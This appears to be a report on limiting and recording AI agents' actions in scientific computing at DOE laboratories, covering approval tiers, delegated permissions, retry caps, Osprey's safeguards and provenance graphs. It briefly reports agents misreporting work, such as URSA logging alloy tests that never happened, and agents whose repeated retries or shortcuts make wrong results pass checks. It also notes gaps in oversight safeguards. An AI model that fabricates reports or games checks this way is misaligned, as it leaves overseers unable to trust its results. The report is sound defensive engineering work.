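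The outcome can also depend on details unrelated to the question. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* describes experiments in which a team leader discusses an engineering problem with a misleading adviser. The number, order and even names of the agents strongly influenced whether the leader accepted the wrong answer.

When a group of agents fails, it's hard to find the step that caused the failure. In research that Ding and colleagues cite, even leading models identified that step only about 14 per cent of the time.

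A debate is more useful for finding things to test than for deciding what is true. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend using reviewers from different model families and basing the verdict on automatic checks and a rerun of the analysis as well as votes. In the coffee example, one agent might object that the program ignores evaporation. Putting a lid on the cup and taking another reading would be a better response than outvoting that agent.

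### The CM2US confidence signal

CM2US, a Genesis team that works on materials, uses a surrogate model that indicates, with little computation, when a prediction may need more checking. The surrogate has several output branches, and a small network sets how much weight each branch gets for a given structure. The workflow treats the prediction as fairly routine if one branch dominates, but can trigger more validation, including a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, if the weight is spread across several.

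Britton and colleagues stress that this signal is only a warning. A prediction can be right when the weights are spread out and wrong when one branch dominates, so the signal can make the workflow more cautious but can't certify a result.

Suppose, for example, that the surrogate makes 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong. The signal flags 200, including 30 of the wrong ones. Checking those 200 is a good use of time, because 15 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 5 per cent overall. But the other 800 include 20 wrong predictions, and a laboratory that treated the lack of a warning as approval would accept all 20.

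If nobody ever checked the 800 unflagged predictions, the rule would make little difference, because treating a prediction as routine would amount to certifying it. A laboratory could guard against this by running the quantum calculation on a random sample of the 800. A sample of 100 would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20 errors. The team would need to repeat the sampling when it moved to a new family of materials, because the surrogate could be wrong more often there even while one branch still dominated.

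## How are an agent's actions kept within limits?

An agent with access to a supercomputer can waste a month's computing time or overwrite another user's data before anyone reads its report. To prevent this, engineers put software between the agent and the machine. The agent proposes an action, and other programs, sometimes with a person, decide whether to carry it out.

The Genesis Mission's advice on keeping an agent's actions within limits is catalogued in *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, a May 2026 draft by Britton and colleagues. The team sent a detailed form to about a dozen Genesis projects, then collected about 143 shorter responses from across DOE. They used AI to help analyse the responses and draft the text, which they are still reviewing for accuracy.

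The chapters also list open questions about their own evidence, some of them basic. These include whether there are examples of correction loops that run in production and not just in prototypes, and what evidence exists on how much approval requests burden operators. The advice is therefore better read as engineering judgement that many teams seem to share than as tested findings.

### A simulation campaign, from plan to execution

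Suppose the agent in the reactor study wants to know how the casing temperature depends on the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water. It proposes testing every combination of 20 values of each, which makes 400 runs. Each run needs two of the supercomputer's nodes (its individual computers) for three hours, so the campaign would use 2,400 node-hours.

The agent first has to submit its plan as a form with fixed fields for the code version, the range of each input, the nodes and hours per run, the project to be charged and the output directory. This lets a program check the plan, which it couldn't do with a sentence such as "I'll do a broad sweep at low flow".

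A program then checks that the plan's pump speeds stay within the agreed 40 to 100 per cent, that the materials have plausible properties and that the total node-hours fit within the project's allocation. If the agent had entered 180, meaning minutes, in a field that takes hours, the campaign would come to 144,000 node-hours, and the program would send the plan back. Britton and colleagues advise keeping the feedback short and specific, because naming the broken limit helps an agent more than a long critique does.

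The plan also gets a risk tier, which determines what else has to happen before it runs. Britton and colleagues suggest letting low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically, adding machine checks for medium-risk ones and requiring a named person's approval for high-risk ones. For the reactor agent, the tiers might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

| Tier | Example | Needed before it runs |
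|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 50 node-hours, writing only to a new directory | Automatic validation |
| Medium | 50 to 1,000 node-hours | Validation, plus a ten-run trial that passes the energy-balance check |
| High | Over 1,000 node-hours, or any change to the simulation code or existing data | All of the above, plus approval by a named engineer who records the reason |

These tiers follow the roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who propose matching an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and increasing it only when evidence supports doing so. Cost alone would be a poor guide, because a one-minute job that deletes the only copy of the test-rig measurements belongs in the top tier.

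The campaign would use 2,400 node-hours, so it needs an engineer's approval. The engineer notices that the reactor never reaches eight of the 20 water temperatures and removes them, which leaves 240 runs and 1,440 node-hours. The program validates the plan again after the edit, because the engineer may have made a typing error.

The approval covers only this plan. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each approval to a specific target and change, and checking it again just before execution. If the agent later needs 100 more runs, it has to request approval again, even if its memory includes the engineer's approval of the first batch. A script or a second agent should not be able to reach the same machine by a route that skips the check.

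A human-reviewed program then submits the jobs. If the connection drops just afterwards and no reply arrives, submitting them again could double the compute use to 2,880 node-hours. Du and colleagues therefore recommend first checking the scheduler to see what happened.

### Why retries need a cap

When a run fails, it makes sense to let the agent read the error message and try again. Britton and colleagues recommend a small, fixed number of attempts, after which the agent must stop and record why. They warn that unlimited retries waste computing, hide instability and create an illusion of convergence. A loop that ends only when a result passes the checks will always appear to have converged on an acceptable answer, even if it is wrong.

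Suppose 40 of the 240 runs crash. Thirty have ordinary faults, and on each attempt the agent repairs 60 per cent of those still failing. In the other ten, the water boils, which this simulation code can't model, so no correct repair exists. But on each attempt there is a 2 per cent chance that some change, such as a looser numerical tolerance, lets one of these runs finish and pass the checks anyway.

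With three attempts per run, the agent repairs about 28 of the 30 ordinary faults, and there is a fair chance that none of the ten boiling cases passes. With 50 attempts, it repairs all 30, but about six of the boiling cases also pass, each with a meaningless temperature.

The cap on retries also keeps failures visible. With a limit of three attempts, the engineer would see about eleven unresolved runs, most of them at low pump speeds, and could work out that the code stops being valid there. If the agent could retry indefinitely, the report might show 240 successes, and the engineer could miss the problem.

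The retry limit of three is only a guess. Britton and colleagues list acceptable retry limits among the questions they still want evidence on. A laboratory could choose its own limit by recording which attempt succeeded in each run and having an engineer check a sample of the runs that succeeded only on later attempts.

### What happens when the agent has to stop

The team should decide in advance what happens when the agent reaches the cap, because people under time pressure make poor rules. Unresolved runs could go to an engineer or to the script the engineers used before they had an agent. Britton and colleagues recommend using such a fallback occasionally, since a script that nobody has run for a year may no longer work.

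A simulation campaign is easy to stop because the finished runs stay on disk, but physical equipment can be harder to stop. If an agent halts halfway through a series of magnet adjustments, it may leave the machine in an unintended state. Du and colleagues point out that an operation across several systems can finish only in part, so the recovery steps need to be reviewed beforehand. They add that software shouldn't report a job as cancelled until the system running it has confirmed the cancellation.

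### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Britton and colleagues advise against connecting an agent to a laboratory's computers through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and often has broad access. This is the easiest way to connect an agent, but it can then do more damage than any one user could, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards who authorised an action. If the agent has no access, however, scientists have to copy its commands by hand.

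They recommend delegated authority, which means the agent acts for a named person or role with only part of that person's permissions, and only for a limited time. In the reactor study, the engineer's account might be able to use 100,000 node-hours and delete the group's shared files. For this campaign, the engineer could give the agent permission until Friday evening to submit two-node jobs to one project, use at most 2,200 node-hours, including room for retries, and write to one directory. If the agent goes badly wrong, the group could lose up to 2,200 node-hours and the contents of that directory.

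The expiry date matters because people forget to withdraw permissions. Britton and colleagues suggest matching it to an existing end date, such as the end of a project or of a scientist's booked time on an instrument. The laboratory should also be able to cancel the permission immediately, and should test that this works.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe even narrower permissions, which are signed and last for a single use of a tool. Commercial systems already issue these, but the laboratories' identity systems would need to be extended to support them. The roadmap names identity and delegated authority as the most often cited obstacle to connecting agents across institutions, since an agent at one laboratory may need to use a supercomputer at another without holding a powerful, long-lived password for it.

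Delegation determines only what the agent is permitted to do. An agent may have permission to submit 240 jobs, but all of them could be wrong, so the plan also needs to be validated.

### What supercomputing centres allow now

Current practice is less precise. NERSC, the supercomputing centre at Berkeley Lab, tells users that a coding agent has their permissions and that they remain responsible for everything it does. It recommends a mode that lets the agent change files only inside one working directory. The agent can still read everything the user can, and the limit on changes depends on how the user has set up the software. This mode gives some of the protection of delegated authority, but has no spending cap or expiry date.

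NERSC also recommends that users review an agent's plan before the agent runs anything, and asks them to keep long or demanding jobs off the login nodes, the shared computers where people edit files and submit work. To run an agent without approval prompts, NERSC suggests using an isolated container with no network access and read-only copies of the data.

Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for an agent's commands as if they had typed them, and Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* forbids running agents with elevated privileges.

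Computing centres disagree about whether agents may submit jobs. NCAR, the US atmospheric research centre, tells users to have their assistants send heavy work to the batch system and provides a command for doing so. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* prohibits agents from submitting jobs on their own, though they may run commands that a user has reviewed and approved. It also bans agents that start other agents. Los Alamos's URSA, which wrote and ran code without human approval, would probably break Arizona's rules.

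Under the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, safeguards that exist only in an agent's instructions don't count as human oversight. This is sensible because a model can fail to follow an instruction, as URSA did when it kept reporting alloy tests.

At the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's large X-ray facility, one limit is outside the agent, in the software that controls an instrument. Du and colleagues describe a tool called BAIT MCP that connects agents to this software, which has a single slot for operations that move hardware. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the software rejects the command because the scan already occupies the slot. The agent can still read the motor's position, because readings don't use the slot.

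Du and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this protection. The software can't detect an operator moving the motor by hand or another program controlling it directly. BAIT MCP also has no approval step and relies on the agent's software to provide one. If a team connects an agent whose software lacks that step, the agent can move hardware without review.

### GridMind: the surrogate ranks and the solver decides

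An agent can be limited to interpreting requests, with conventional software doing the calculations. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) describes an Argonne system that works this way and lets engineers ask about a power grid in ordinary language. Language-model agents interpret each request and pass it to conventional solvers. One solver finds the best generator settings that meet demand without overloading the grid, and another tests whether the grid can withstand the loss of any single component. On standard test grids, the system gave correct solutions with every language model that Jin and Kim tried, including small ones, which is less surprising given that the solvers did the arithmetic.

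GridMind has since become part of GridAI. In GridAI, a surrogate model ranks grid emergencies, and a physics-based simulation then solves them again. The surrogate's numbers are used only for the ranking.

Each surrogate prediction also comes with physical checks, such as how many voltages are out of bounds and whether the power balances. If the generators supply 1,000 megawatts while customers and line losses take 1,030, the prediction is wrong by at least 30 megawatts. The team can also replace the surrogate with a conventional solver with the same interface, which gives GridMind a slower but trusted fallback.

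The design limits the effects of errors in the training data, such as those found in GridAI's. Britton and colleagues report that a bug in the data-loading software mislabelled one of the quantities the surrogate was learning to predict, and that some hurricane cases had no labels for transformers. The team corrected the datasets, but if it had missed these errors, the surrogate could still have left a dangerous hurricane off the list.

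### Osprey in the control room

Osprey, developed at Berkeley Lab, lets agents work with particle accelerators. It was first used at the Advanced Light Source, where electrons circulating in a ring produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations, so a mistake there affects all of their users at once. Any interruption to the beam typically means at least 30 minutes of lost time, and sometimes several hours, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025).

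Osprey separates reading data from changing settings. An agent may search records, retrieve old measurements and analyse them without asking for approval. At the Advanced Light Source, an operator must approve any action that changes a setting. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the original design, in which the agent must produce a complete plan before it uses any tool, and an operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. The design also limits the number of retries.

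Osprey's *Architecture Overview* follows one request through the latest version of the software. An operator asks the agent to raise the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 amps. The agent looks up the magnet's control channel, reads the present value of 1.2 amps and requests 1.7. The software first checks a kill switch that can block all changes. It then compares 1.7 with the channel's permitted range and checks the size of the step against the largest allowed. If the request passes, the software shows the operator the channel and value. Once the operator approves, Osprey makes the change and confirms that the setting is 1.7.

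The limits would stop a request for 170 amps, but not a request for 1.7 amps in the wrong magnet. Only an operator who reads the channel name would catch that. Confirming the setting wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong magnet would also read 1.7 amps. An independent measurement of the beam's position would show whether the change had the intended effect.

Facilities can weaken the approval step through Osprey's settings, which let a tool require approval always, never, or only when the language model decides to ask. The last option makes the safeguard depend on the model's judgement, which it is supposed to check, so it seems a poor choice for any tool that changes the machine.

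The best-known result comes from a test at the Advanced Light Source. The team asked Osprey to open and close the gaps in a set of magnets while measuring the width of the beam, to see whether the width depended on the direction of movement. Osprey found the channels, looked up three days of past settings, wrote the script and, with approval, ran the scan. As the team expected, the plots showed that the width did not depend on direction.

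Hellert and colleagues say that Osprey cut preparation time from several hours to a few minutes, or by about a factor of 100. The measurement still took about an hour, so if an expert would have needed five hours to write the script, the whole job fell from six hours to just over one. The comparison comes from a single task, and the manual time is an estimate of what such work usually takes.

*Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports that seven DOE accelerator facilities had Osprey by May 2026. Berkeley Lab now puts the number at eight. At SLAC's X-ray laser, Osprey set up an optimisation routine that "substantially improved" pulse intensity, though the paper gives no figure. At Fermilab, it found within minutes that an explanation from an old logbook didn't fit the machine's current configuration, and experts there agreed.

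Argonne has been more cautious, and most of its Osprey deployment is read-only. An agent looking for the cause of a 60-hertz wobble in the beam found a magnet power supply that was much noisier than its neighbours, and staff will now inspect it. Agents that can change settings are restricted to approved channels and well-defined measurements, such as a magnet scan that runs an existing routine. Osprey can't yet settle conflicts between two agents that try to use the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical problem so far because so few agents can change anything.

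These results show that Osprey can save time and find real faults. They are weaker evidence that its safeguards work, because Hellert and colleagues don't report how many requests the limits blocked or how many mistakes operators caught. An operator's approval doesn't by itself show that they read the request carefully.

### What the limits cost

Checking an agent's plans takes time. If a plan reaches an engineer at six on Friday evening and the engineer opens it at nine on Monday morning, the campaign starts 63 hours late. A laboratory that bought an agent to work overnight and at weekends loses much of the benefit. Tiers reduce the delay by letting work that uses few resources continue, and a laboratory could also have someone on call to approve plans that use more.

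Limits can also block good ideas. Suppose the results suggest that boiling begins just below 40 per cent pump speed, and the agent proposes a run at 35 per cent. The validation program rejects it, although it may be the most interesting run in the study. Britton and colleagues suggest hard limits for actions that affect equipment or can't be undone, and scoring or staged review for exploratory work. In this case, the program could send the proposal to the engineer to decide. Reviewing 20 blocked proposals each month would also show whether the limits were too strict.

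The third drawback is approval fatigue. Approving each of the 240 jobs separately, at 20 seconds apiece, would take the engineer 80 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the two-hundredth. NERSC warns that too many routine requests make approval meaningless. Approving one plan for the whole campaign avoids this, as does isolating the agent so that harmless actions need no approval. Britton and colleagues recommend requiring approval only where a real hazard begins. This reduces how much people have to review but doesn't guarantee that they will review it carefully.

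Britton and colleagues consider fixed rules safer than having the agent ask for approval only when it is unsure, unless its confidence estimates are trustworthy. The Princeton reliability tests suggest that they often aren't, so asking only when unsure may be a risky way to reduce all three drawbacks.

Engineers could loosen the limits more slowly by following the roadmap's principle. If 60 similar plans in a row passed careful review without a serious fault, that would be good evidence of a fault rate below 5 per cent, as with the 60 test cases for the reactor agent. Engineers could then let the agent run plans of that kind without review. This would take six weeks at ten medium-tier plans a week. At one high-tier plan a week it would take more than a year, and by then the company behind the model would probably have replaced it. Agents may therefore gain autonomy quickly in smaller, more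 frequent work, while the largest campaigns still need a person's approval.

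## What record must a run leave so that others can reproduce it?

A year after the pump-speed campaign, a regulator might ask how the agent concluded that the casing stays 80 degrees below its safety limit. Suppose an engineer gives the agent the original request again, and it now reports a margin of 74 degrees. One of the studies could contain an error, the developer could have changed the model, or the agent could have made different but equally reasonable choices. To find out which happened, the engineer needs a record of what the agent did the first time.

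### Why the same request can lead to a different study

A language model writes text in small pieces, usually picking each one at random from several weighted candidates. Suppose a study includes ten decisions, each with two reasonable options, and the agent picks the more common option 90 per cent of the time. Two runs will agree on any one decision 82 per cent of the time, but on all ten only 14 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁰). Turning off the random choice helps, but the agents in the Princeton reliability tests were still inconsistent after the researchers turned it off where they could.

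Rounding can also make a repeated run give a different result. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits might add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. A supercomputer splits a long sum among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Real machines keep about 16 digits, so the differences are tiny, but they can change what an agent does. If the reactor agent must hand over any result less than 40 degrees from the limit, it will keep a result that is 40.00001 degrees away and hand over one that is 39.99999 degrees away.

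Commercial models also change, sometimes without a new name. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a system that records agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

An agent makes many of its decisions in exchanges that nobody reads. If a study involves 200 model calls of 5,000 words each, reading them all would take about 67 hours. *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher interrupts an agent halfway through a change, so the training program uses a new division of the data while the evaluation program still uses the old one. Both programs still run, so the error can go unnoticed, but every later accuracy figure is meaningless because the evaluation now includes training data. When the researcher tries to go back to an earlier set-up, the code is still in the chat, but the library versions and the order of the data are lost, so the old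 score can't be reproduced exactly.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

**Repeating** a run exactly means giving the agent the same request and getting the same choices and the same numerical results, down to the last digit. This helps find bugs, but it requires the same model weights, software, data and random seeds, and often the same hardware. A September paper about the same recording system, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes an "exact" mode that starts only if these conditions hold. In the October paper, that mode only reports whether a run would meet them.

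Reproducing a result from the record is easier because it doesn't need the agent. An engineer reruns the saved input decks, scripts and code versions and checks that they give the numbers in the report. For every result published in *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent, the team deposited the solution, the program that verifies it, the task text and the agents' notebooks and code. Anyone can therefore check the results, although running the agent again will produce different proposals. The team reports only one sequence of sessions per problem, so readers can't tell how often the agent would succeed.

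**Replicating** a finding means testing it with a different method, such as another simulation code or a test rig. Anyone can rerun the coffee program and get 57.5 °C, but they need a thermometer to find out that the real cup is at 52 °C.

Only people with clearance can reproduce classified work. The National Academies suggest controlled-access facilities where staff can reproduce results without exposing sensitive material. One weapons laboratory could reproduce another's results in this way.

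### When a company owns the model

A laboratory can't count on repeating a run exactly if a company hosts the model, and can't repeat it exactly once the company withdraws the model. The laboratory can still reproduce the simulations from the record, and it can replicate the finding with any model or without one.

Some steps may depend on the model's judgement, such as reading a plot to choose the next design. For these, *NovaFabric* has a replay mode that reruns the recorded command using the stored model and tool responses. This tests whether the surrounding software still gives the same result, but not whether the model would make the same judgement again.

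To test whether a conclusion depends on one lucky run, the laboratory has to run the study several times while the model is still available. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends reporting how much the results vary and stating which parts nobody can reproduce. If five runs of the reactor study gave margins between 78 and 81 degrees, the conclusion would not depend on any single run, though all five could contain the same mistake.

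The laboratory also needs to know which model it is using. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), an experiment with about 2,900 model responses, the software checked the model's name and technical settings before each run. Without this check, the researchers could have compared a model with itself under two names. A company can change a model without changing its name, so a laboratory could run the same few test cases every week and look for a shift in the answers.

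Models with public weights avoid much of this trouble because the laboratory can keep its own copy. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want such models to come with clear information about their training data, since reproducing a result may require knowing what the model learned from.

Restricting what the model does can also limit the problem. *ADEPT* (George, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which an agent plans the work but established scientific programs do the calculations. The agent can call these programs only through interfaces with fixed types of input. It may plan a different study each time, but an engineer with a list of its calls can repeat the calculations without the agent.

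### What to keep

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that the natural unit of reproducibility is the whole run, not just its result. For the reactor campaign, a sufficient record would look roughly like this:

| Item | What the record holds | What it lets an engineer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and approvals | The plan for 400 runs, the engineer's cut to 240 and the reason | Who decided what to run |
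| Prompts and responses | The full text, including any documents the agent retrieved | What the agent knew when it made a choice |
| Tool calls | Every command, with its inputs, output and time | What the agent actually did |
| Data and code versions | The exact decks, materials files, scripts and simulation code | Whether a later run uses the same files |
| Model identity and settings | Provider, version, date of access, randomness settings and seed | Whether the model has changed |
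| Hardware and software | Machine, processor type, number of nodes and library versions | Whether a small difference could be rounding |
| Failed attempts | Every crash and every attempted repair | Whether the agent dropped the cases where water boils |
| Check results | The energy balance for each run, and the version of the check | What the result passed |

Failed attempts are easy to lose because they aren't needed for the final plot. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps records of failed runs because a benchmark score can seem to improve when difficult runs crash and are left out.

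The record should build up automatically. Britton and colleagues warn that handwritten notes tend to fail when work is urgent or complicated. They recommend full records for published or safety-related results and summaries for low-stakes exploration. Text takes little storage space, since a million words is about six megabytes. Simulation output can run to terabytes, but a laboratory can delete some of it if it keeps everything needed to regenerate the deleted files.

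The supercomputer's scheduler and the software that handles the agent's tool calls are better sources for the record than the agent itself. If URSA had kept its own log, it could have recorded alloy tests that never happened. In the system described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a coding agent checks for changes outside its assigned files and also records the outcome, so the record is only as reliable as the agent. The check also misses anything written outside one folder.

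Someone then has to compare the agent's report with the record. Ding and colleagues found that good tools for tracking experiments exist, but agents rarely make this comparison on their own. A short program, like the one that checks the reactor agent's report against the job log, can do much of this comparison.

### How much drift is acceptable?

The National Academies recommend that every scientific foundation model come with a **reproducibility dossier**. It documents the sources of the training data, the random seeds, the hardware and software, and the exact version of the code. It also contains snapshots of the data that can be verified with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.

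The dossier suits a surrogate that a laboratory trains itself. For an agent, it would also need the prompts, tool calls and approvals in the table above. A laboratory couldn't complete a dossier for most commercial models, because the companies keep the training data and often the weights private.

The National Academies also propose a **determinism budget**, which states how much results may drift when the same calculation runs on many processors or with fewer digits. They give no figures, and the right budget depends on the decision being made. In MADA's study of mixing fluids, the scores of the best designs from two of the follow-up studies differed by 0.0023. Their order could not change if each score drifted by up to 0.001, but it could reverse if each drifted by up to 0.002.

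The budget should apply to the numbers people will use. In a turbulent flow, a difference in the sixteenth digit can grow until two runs have swirls in different places, while their average temperatures barely differ. If people need only the average temperature, requiring every point to match would reject the runs unnecessarily.

A tolerance can also be too loose. The acceptance test for the reactor agent allowed repeat runs to differ by up to 2 degrees, which makes sense when the agent sets up each run afresh. But if an engineer reruns the same input deck on the same machine, even a 0.1-degree difference should be explained, and a 2-degree tolerance would hide it.

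### Tracing one wrong number

Provenance is easiest to use as a graph. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), builds the graph from three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a number. An activity, such as a simulation run, uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible, which in PROV can be a person or any software. The table shows a small graph for one run of the reactor study.

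| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare materials | Handbook entry | Materials file 3 | AI agent |
| Write deck | Materials file 3, geometry file 2 | Deck 17 | AI agent |
| Run simulation | Deck 17, simulation code | Output 17 | Submission program |
| Extract peak | Output 17, analysis script | 341 °C | AI agent |
| Draft report | 341 °C | Report | AI agent |

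Suppose an engineer reads the report and expected a peak nearer 365 °C. The engineer works backwards:

1. Output 17 does contain a peak of 341, so the analysis script is fine.
2. Running deck 17 again gives 341, so nothing went wrong during the simulation.
3. The deck gives the casing's conductivity as 17. The code expects watts per centimetre-kelvin, so the value should be 0.17.
4. Materials file 3 also contains 17, so the deck only copied the mistake.
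5. The handbook entry gives 17 watts per metre-kelvin, which is correct.

The agent therefore introduced the error when it prepared the materials file without converting the units, the only step with correct inputs and a wrong output. In a chain of 100 steps, the engineer can find the faulty one in about seven checks by starting in the middle and halving what remains each time.

One can also trace the graph forwards, from an input file to the runs that used it. If 12 of the study's 50 decks used materials file 3 and that file changes, only those 12 runs need repeating. At six node-hours each, that takes 72 node-hours, compared with 300 for repeating all 50.

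*CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) notes that PROV describes what a pipeline did, but not how any one stage calculated its result. If the mistake were inside a 2,000-line analysis script, the engineer could use a graph like this to find the script, but not the mistake inside it.

The graph can also have missing links. An agent might take the conductivity from something it read 50 messages earlier, and no file would show this. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes restricting each step to inputs declared for it in advance. This gives the agent less freedom to use what it comes across, but it makes the links much easier to trust.

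### Adding AI agents to the graph

The graph shows that the agent failed to convert the units, but not why. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), from Oak Ridge and Argonne, addresses this by adding to PROV an element for each AI agent, tool use and model call. Each model call links to its prompt, its response and the model's name and settings. In the reactor example, the engineer could trace materials file 3 back to the prompt that led to it, and might find that nobody had told the agent which units the code expects. The response would show any reasons the model wrote down, but these may not be what determined its choice.

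Souza and colleagues designed the system with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge in mind. As the printer builds a part, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer. Another program scores the options, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each decision informs the next, so one bad choice could affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers. Staff can use the graph to find the data and prompt behind a decision and all the later layers it influenced.

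The team tested these searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The first version of the software also stored only each agent's name and identifier, without details such as the versions of the agent's tools.

### Records at Argonne

*AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes Argonne's AI Scientific Assistant Core, which scientists there use for work on combustion, materials and the safety of energy processes. The system keeps a permanent record of conversations, agents' outputs, tool calls and document searches. Every model call and tool call passes through the same central software, which records which agent made it and where the model was running, so scientists can add a new agent without writing code to record its activity.

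AISAC also updates its searchable document collection only when a user asks. This helps with reproducibility because adding a file doesn't by itself change which documents an agent can find. But Bhattacharya and Som list fixing the model version and identifying documents by their hashes as future work. Until AISAC does both, someone who replays an old run may not be able to confirm that the model and documents are the same.

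GridAI, the electricity-grid project, already hashes its workflow's files. If an analyst changes an input and then changes it back, the workflow can recover the exact earlier state without recomputing anything. For other changes, it can rerun only the stages affected. Britton and colleagues report that reusing earlier results avoids more than half of the computation in a typical session with several questions and makes follow-up studies about twice as fast.

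GridAI's training data are less well protected. The team had no formal system for versioning its datasets and occasionally reprocesses them, which has made some earlier results hard to reproduce. Versioning also matters because a bug mislabelled some of the surrogate's training data, and the team needs to know which models were trained on the faulty version.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't preserve it, as *A Content-Addressed Workflow for Reproducible DANTE Gravitational-Wave Anomaly Analysis* (2026) acknowledges, so a laboratory still needs an archive. Hashes are also too strict for comparing the outputs of parallel simulations, because a difference in the last digit changes the whole hash. That comparison needs a determinism budget, which allows for small numerical differences.

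GridAI's saving comes from reusing results, so it doesn't measure the overhead of recording every action an agent takes. Souza and colleagues don't report how much their software slows a workflow, and Bhattacharya and Som leave measurements of speed and cost to later work.

### When the record is complete and the result is wrong

A run can leave a complete record and still produce a wrong result. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial workflow that compared settings for software that finds genetic variants. One setting was the "padding", the amount of extra DNA included around each region of interest. The source table had two padding labels swapped, so results for 50 appeared under 100 and vice versa. All seven steps ran on this table and passed their required checks, and the workflow named 50 as the best padding, with an average score of 0.284 against 0.247 for 100.

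Then a correction to the table arrived. The software invalidated and recalculated everything that depended on the table, and the best padding changed from 50 to 100, by 0.269 to 0.262. The record made the repair straightforward but could not have revealed the swapped labels. Without the correction, anyone reproducing the study from its record would have got 50 again.

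## Could better agents, or more human review, replace these limits?

The argument for limiting an agent's autonomy to what independent checks can cover rests on four claims:

1. Agents make silent errors.
2. Some laboratory results and actions are costly to get wrong or impossible to undo.
3. An agent's confidence doesn't reveal which of its runs are wrong.
4. Independent checks cost less than the errors they stop.

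If all four claims are true, an agent doing work the checks don't cover will make expensive mistakes that nobody sees and that would have been cheaper to prevent. But each claim fits some laboratory work better than other work. Some people would also relax the limits because they expect human reviewers or better agents to do the checking, or because they think the checks prevent too many discoveries.

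### How far the four claims hold

The evidence for silent errors is strong, and they can stay hidden even when someone checks the answer. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by looking at how the agent had worked.

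Better agents will make such errors less often, but they will also do more work. An agent that gets 1 per cent of its runs wrong and completes 200 a day will produce about 500 wrong results in a working year.

Mistakes in exploratory studies often have minor consequences, but in other work an agent could use up the only sample of a material or miss an event that a telescope can't observe again. A minor mistake can also become serious if someone later uses the result in a design.

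Agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to their errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. In the long tasks studied in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence was 77 per cent halfway through and 65 per cent at the end, but they succeeded only 31 per cent of the time.

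Subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction would correct the average but wouldn't help a laboratory decide which runs to check.

Other signals may do better. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking agents to look for bugs in the work. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), researchers at Salesforce estimated confidence from the whole run with a separate, simple model, rather than asking the agent. On eight benchmarks, this improved calibration and better separated successes from failures. A laboratory would still need runs with known outcomes to test such a model on its own work, and a run like the one with the flies might look normal.

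Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the result. Suppose a result has a probability p of being wrong, a check catches a share d of wrong results, and a wrong result that gets through costs L. The check is worth running if

pdL > C + (1 − p)rV,

where C is the cost of the check, r is the share of good results it rejects, and V is the cost of rejecting one.

For example, suppose 5 per cent of an agent's alloy predictions are wrong, and each wrong one wastes a $50,000 furnace experiment. A check that catches 80 per cent of these errors saves an average of $2,000 per prediction. If the check costs $200 per prediction to run, and also rejects 2 per cent of good predictions at a cost of $1,000 each, its average total cost is $219 per prediction, so it is clearly worthwhile. But if each error would waste only $100 of someone's time, the same check would save an average of $4 per prediction,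 far less than it costs.

Other checks are too expensive. If the only independent check were a $5 million experiment that also caught 80 per cent of wrong results, it would pay for itself only if a wrong result cost more than $125 million.

The limits should therefore be loose where mistakes do little harm. But an agent should not get more freedom just because its result is expensive to check, since the result is still untested and someone still has to decide whether to act on it.

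### Can people review the work?

Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 200 runs a day, each with 30 decisions that could affect the result. At five minutes a decision, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or a day's work for about 63 people. If the agents escalated only 2 per cent of the decisions, the review would take ten hours.

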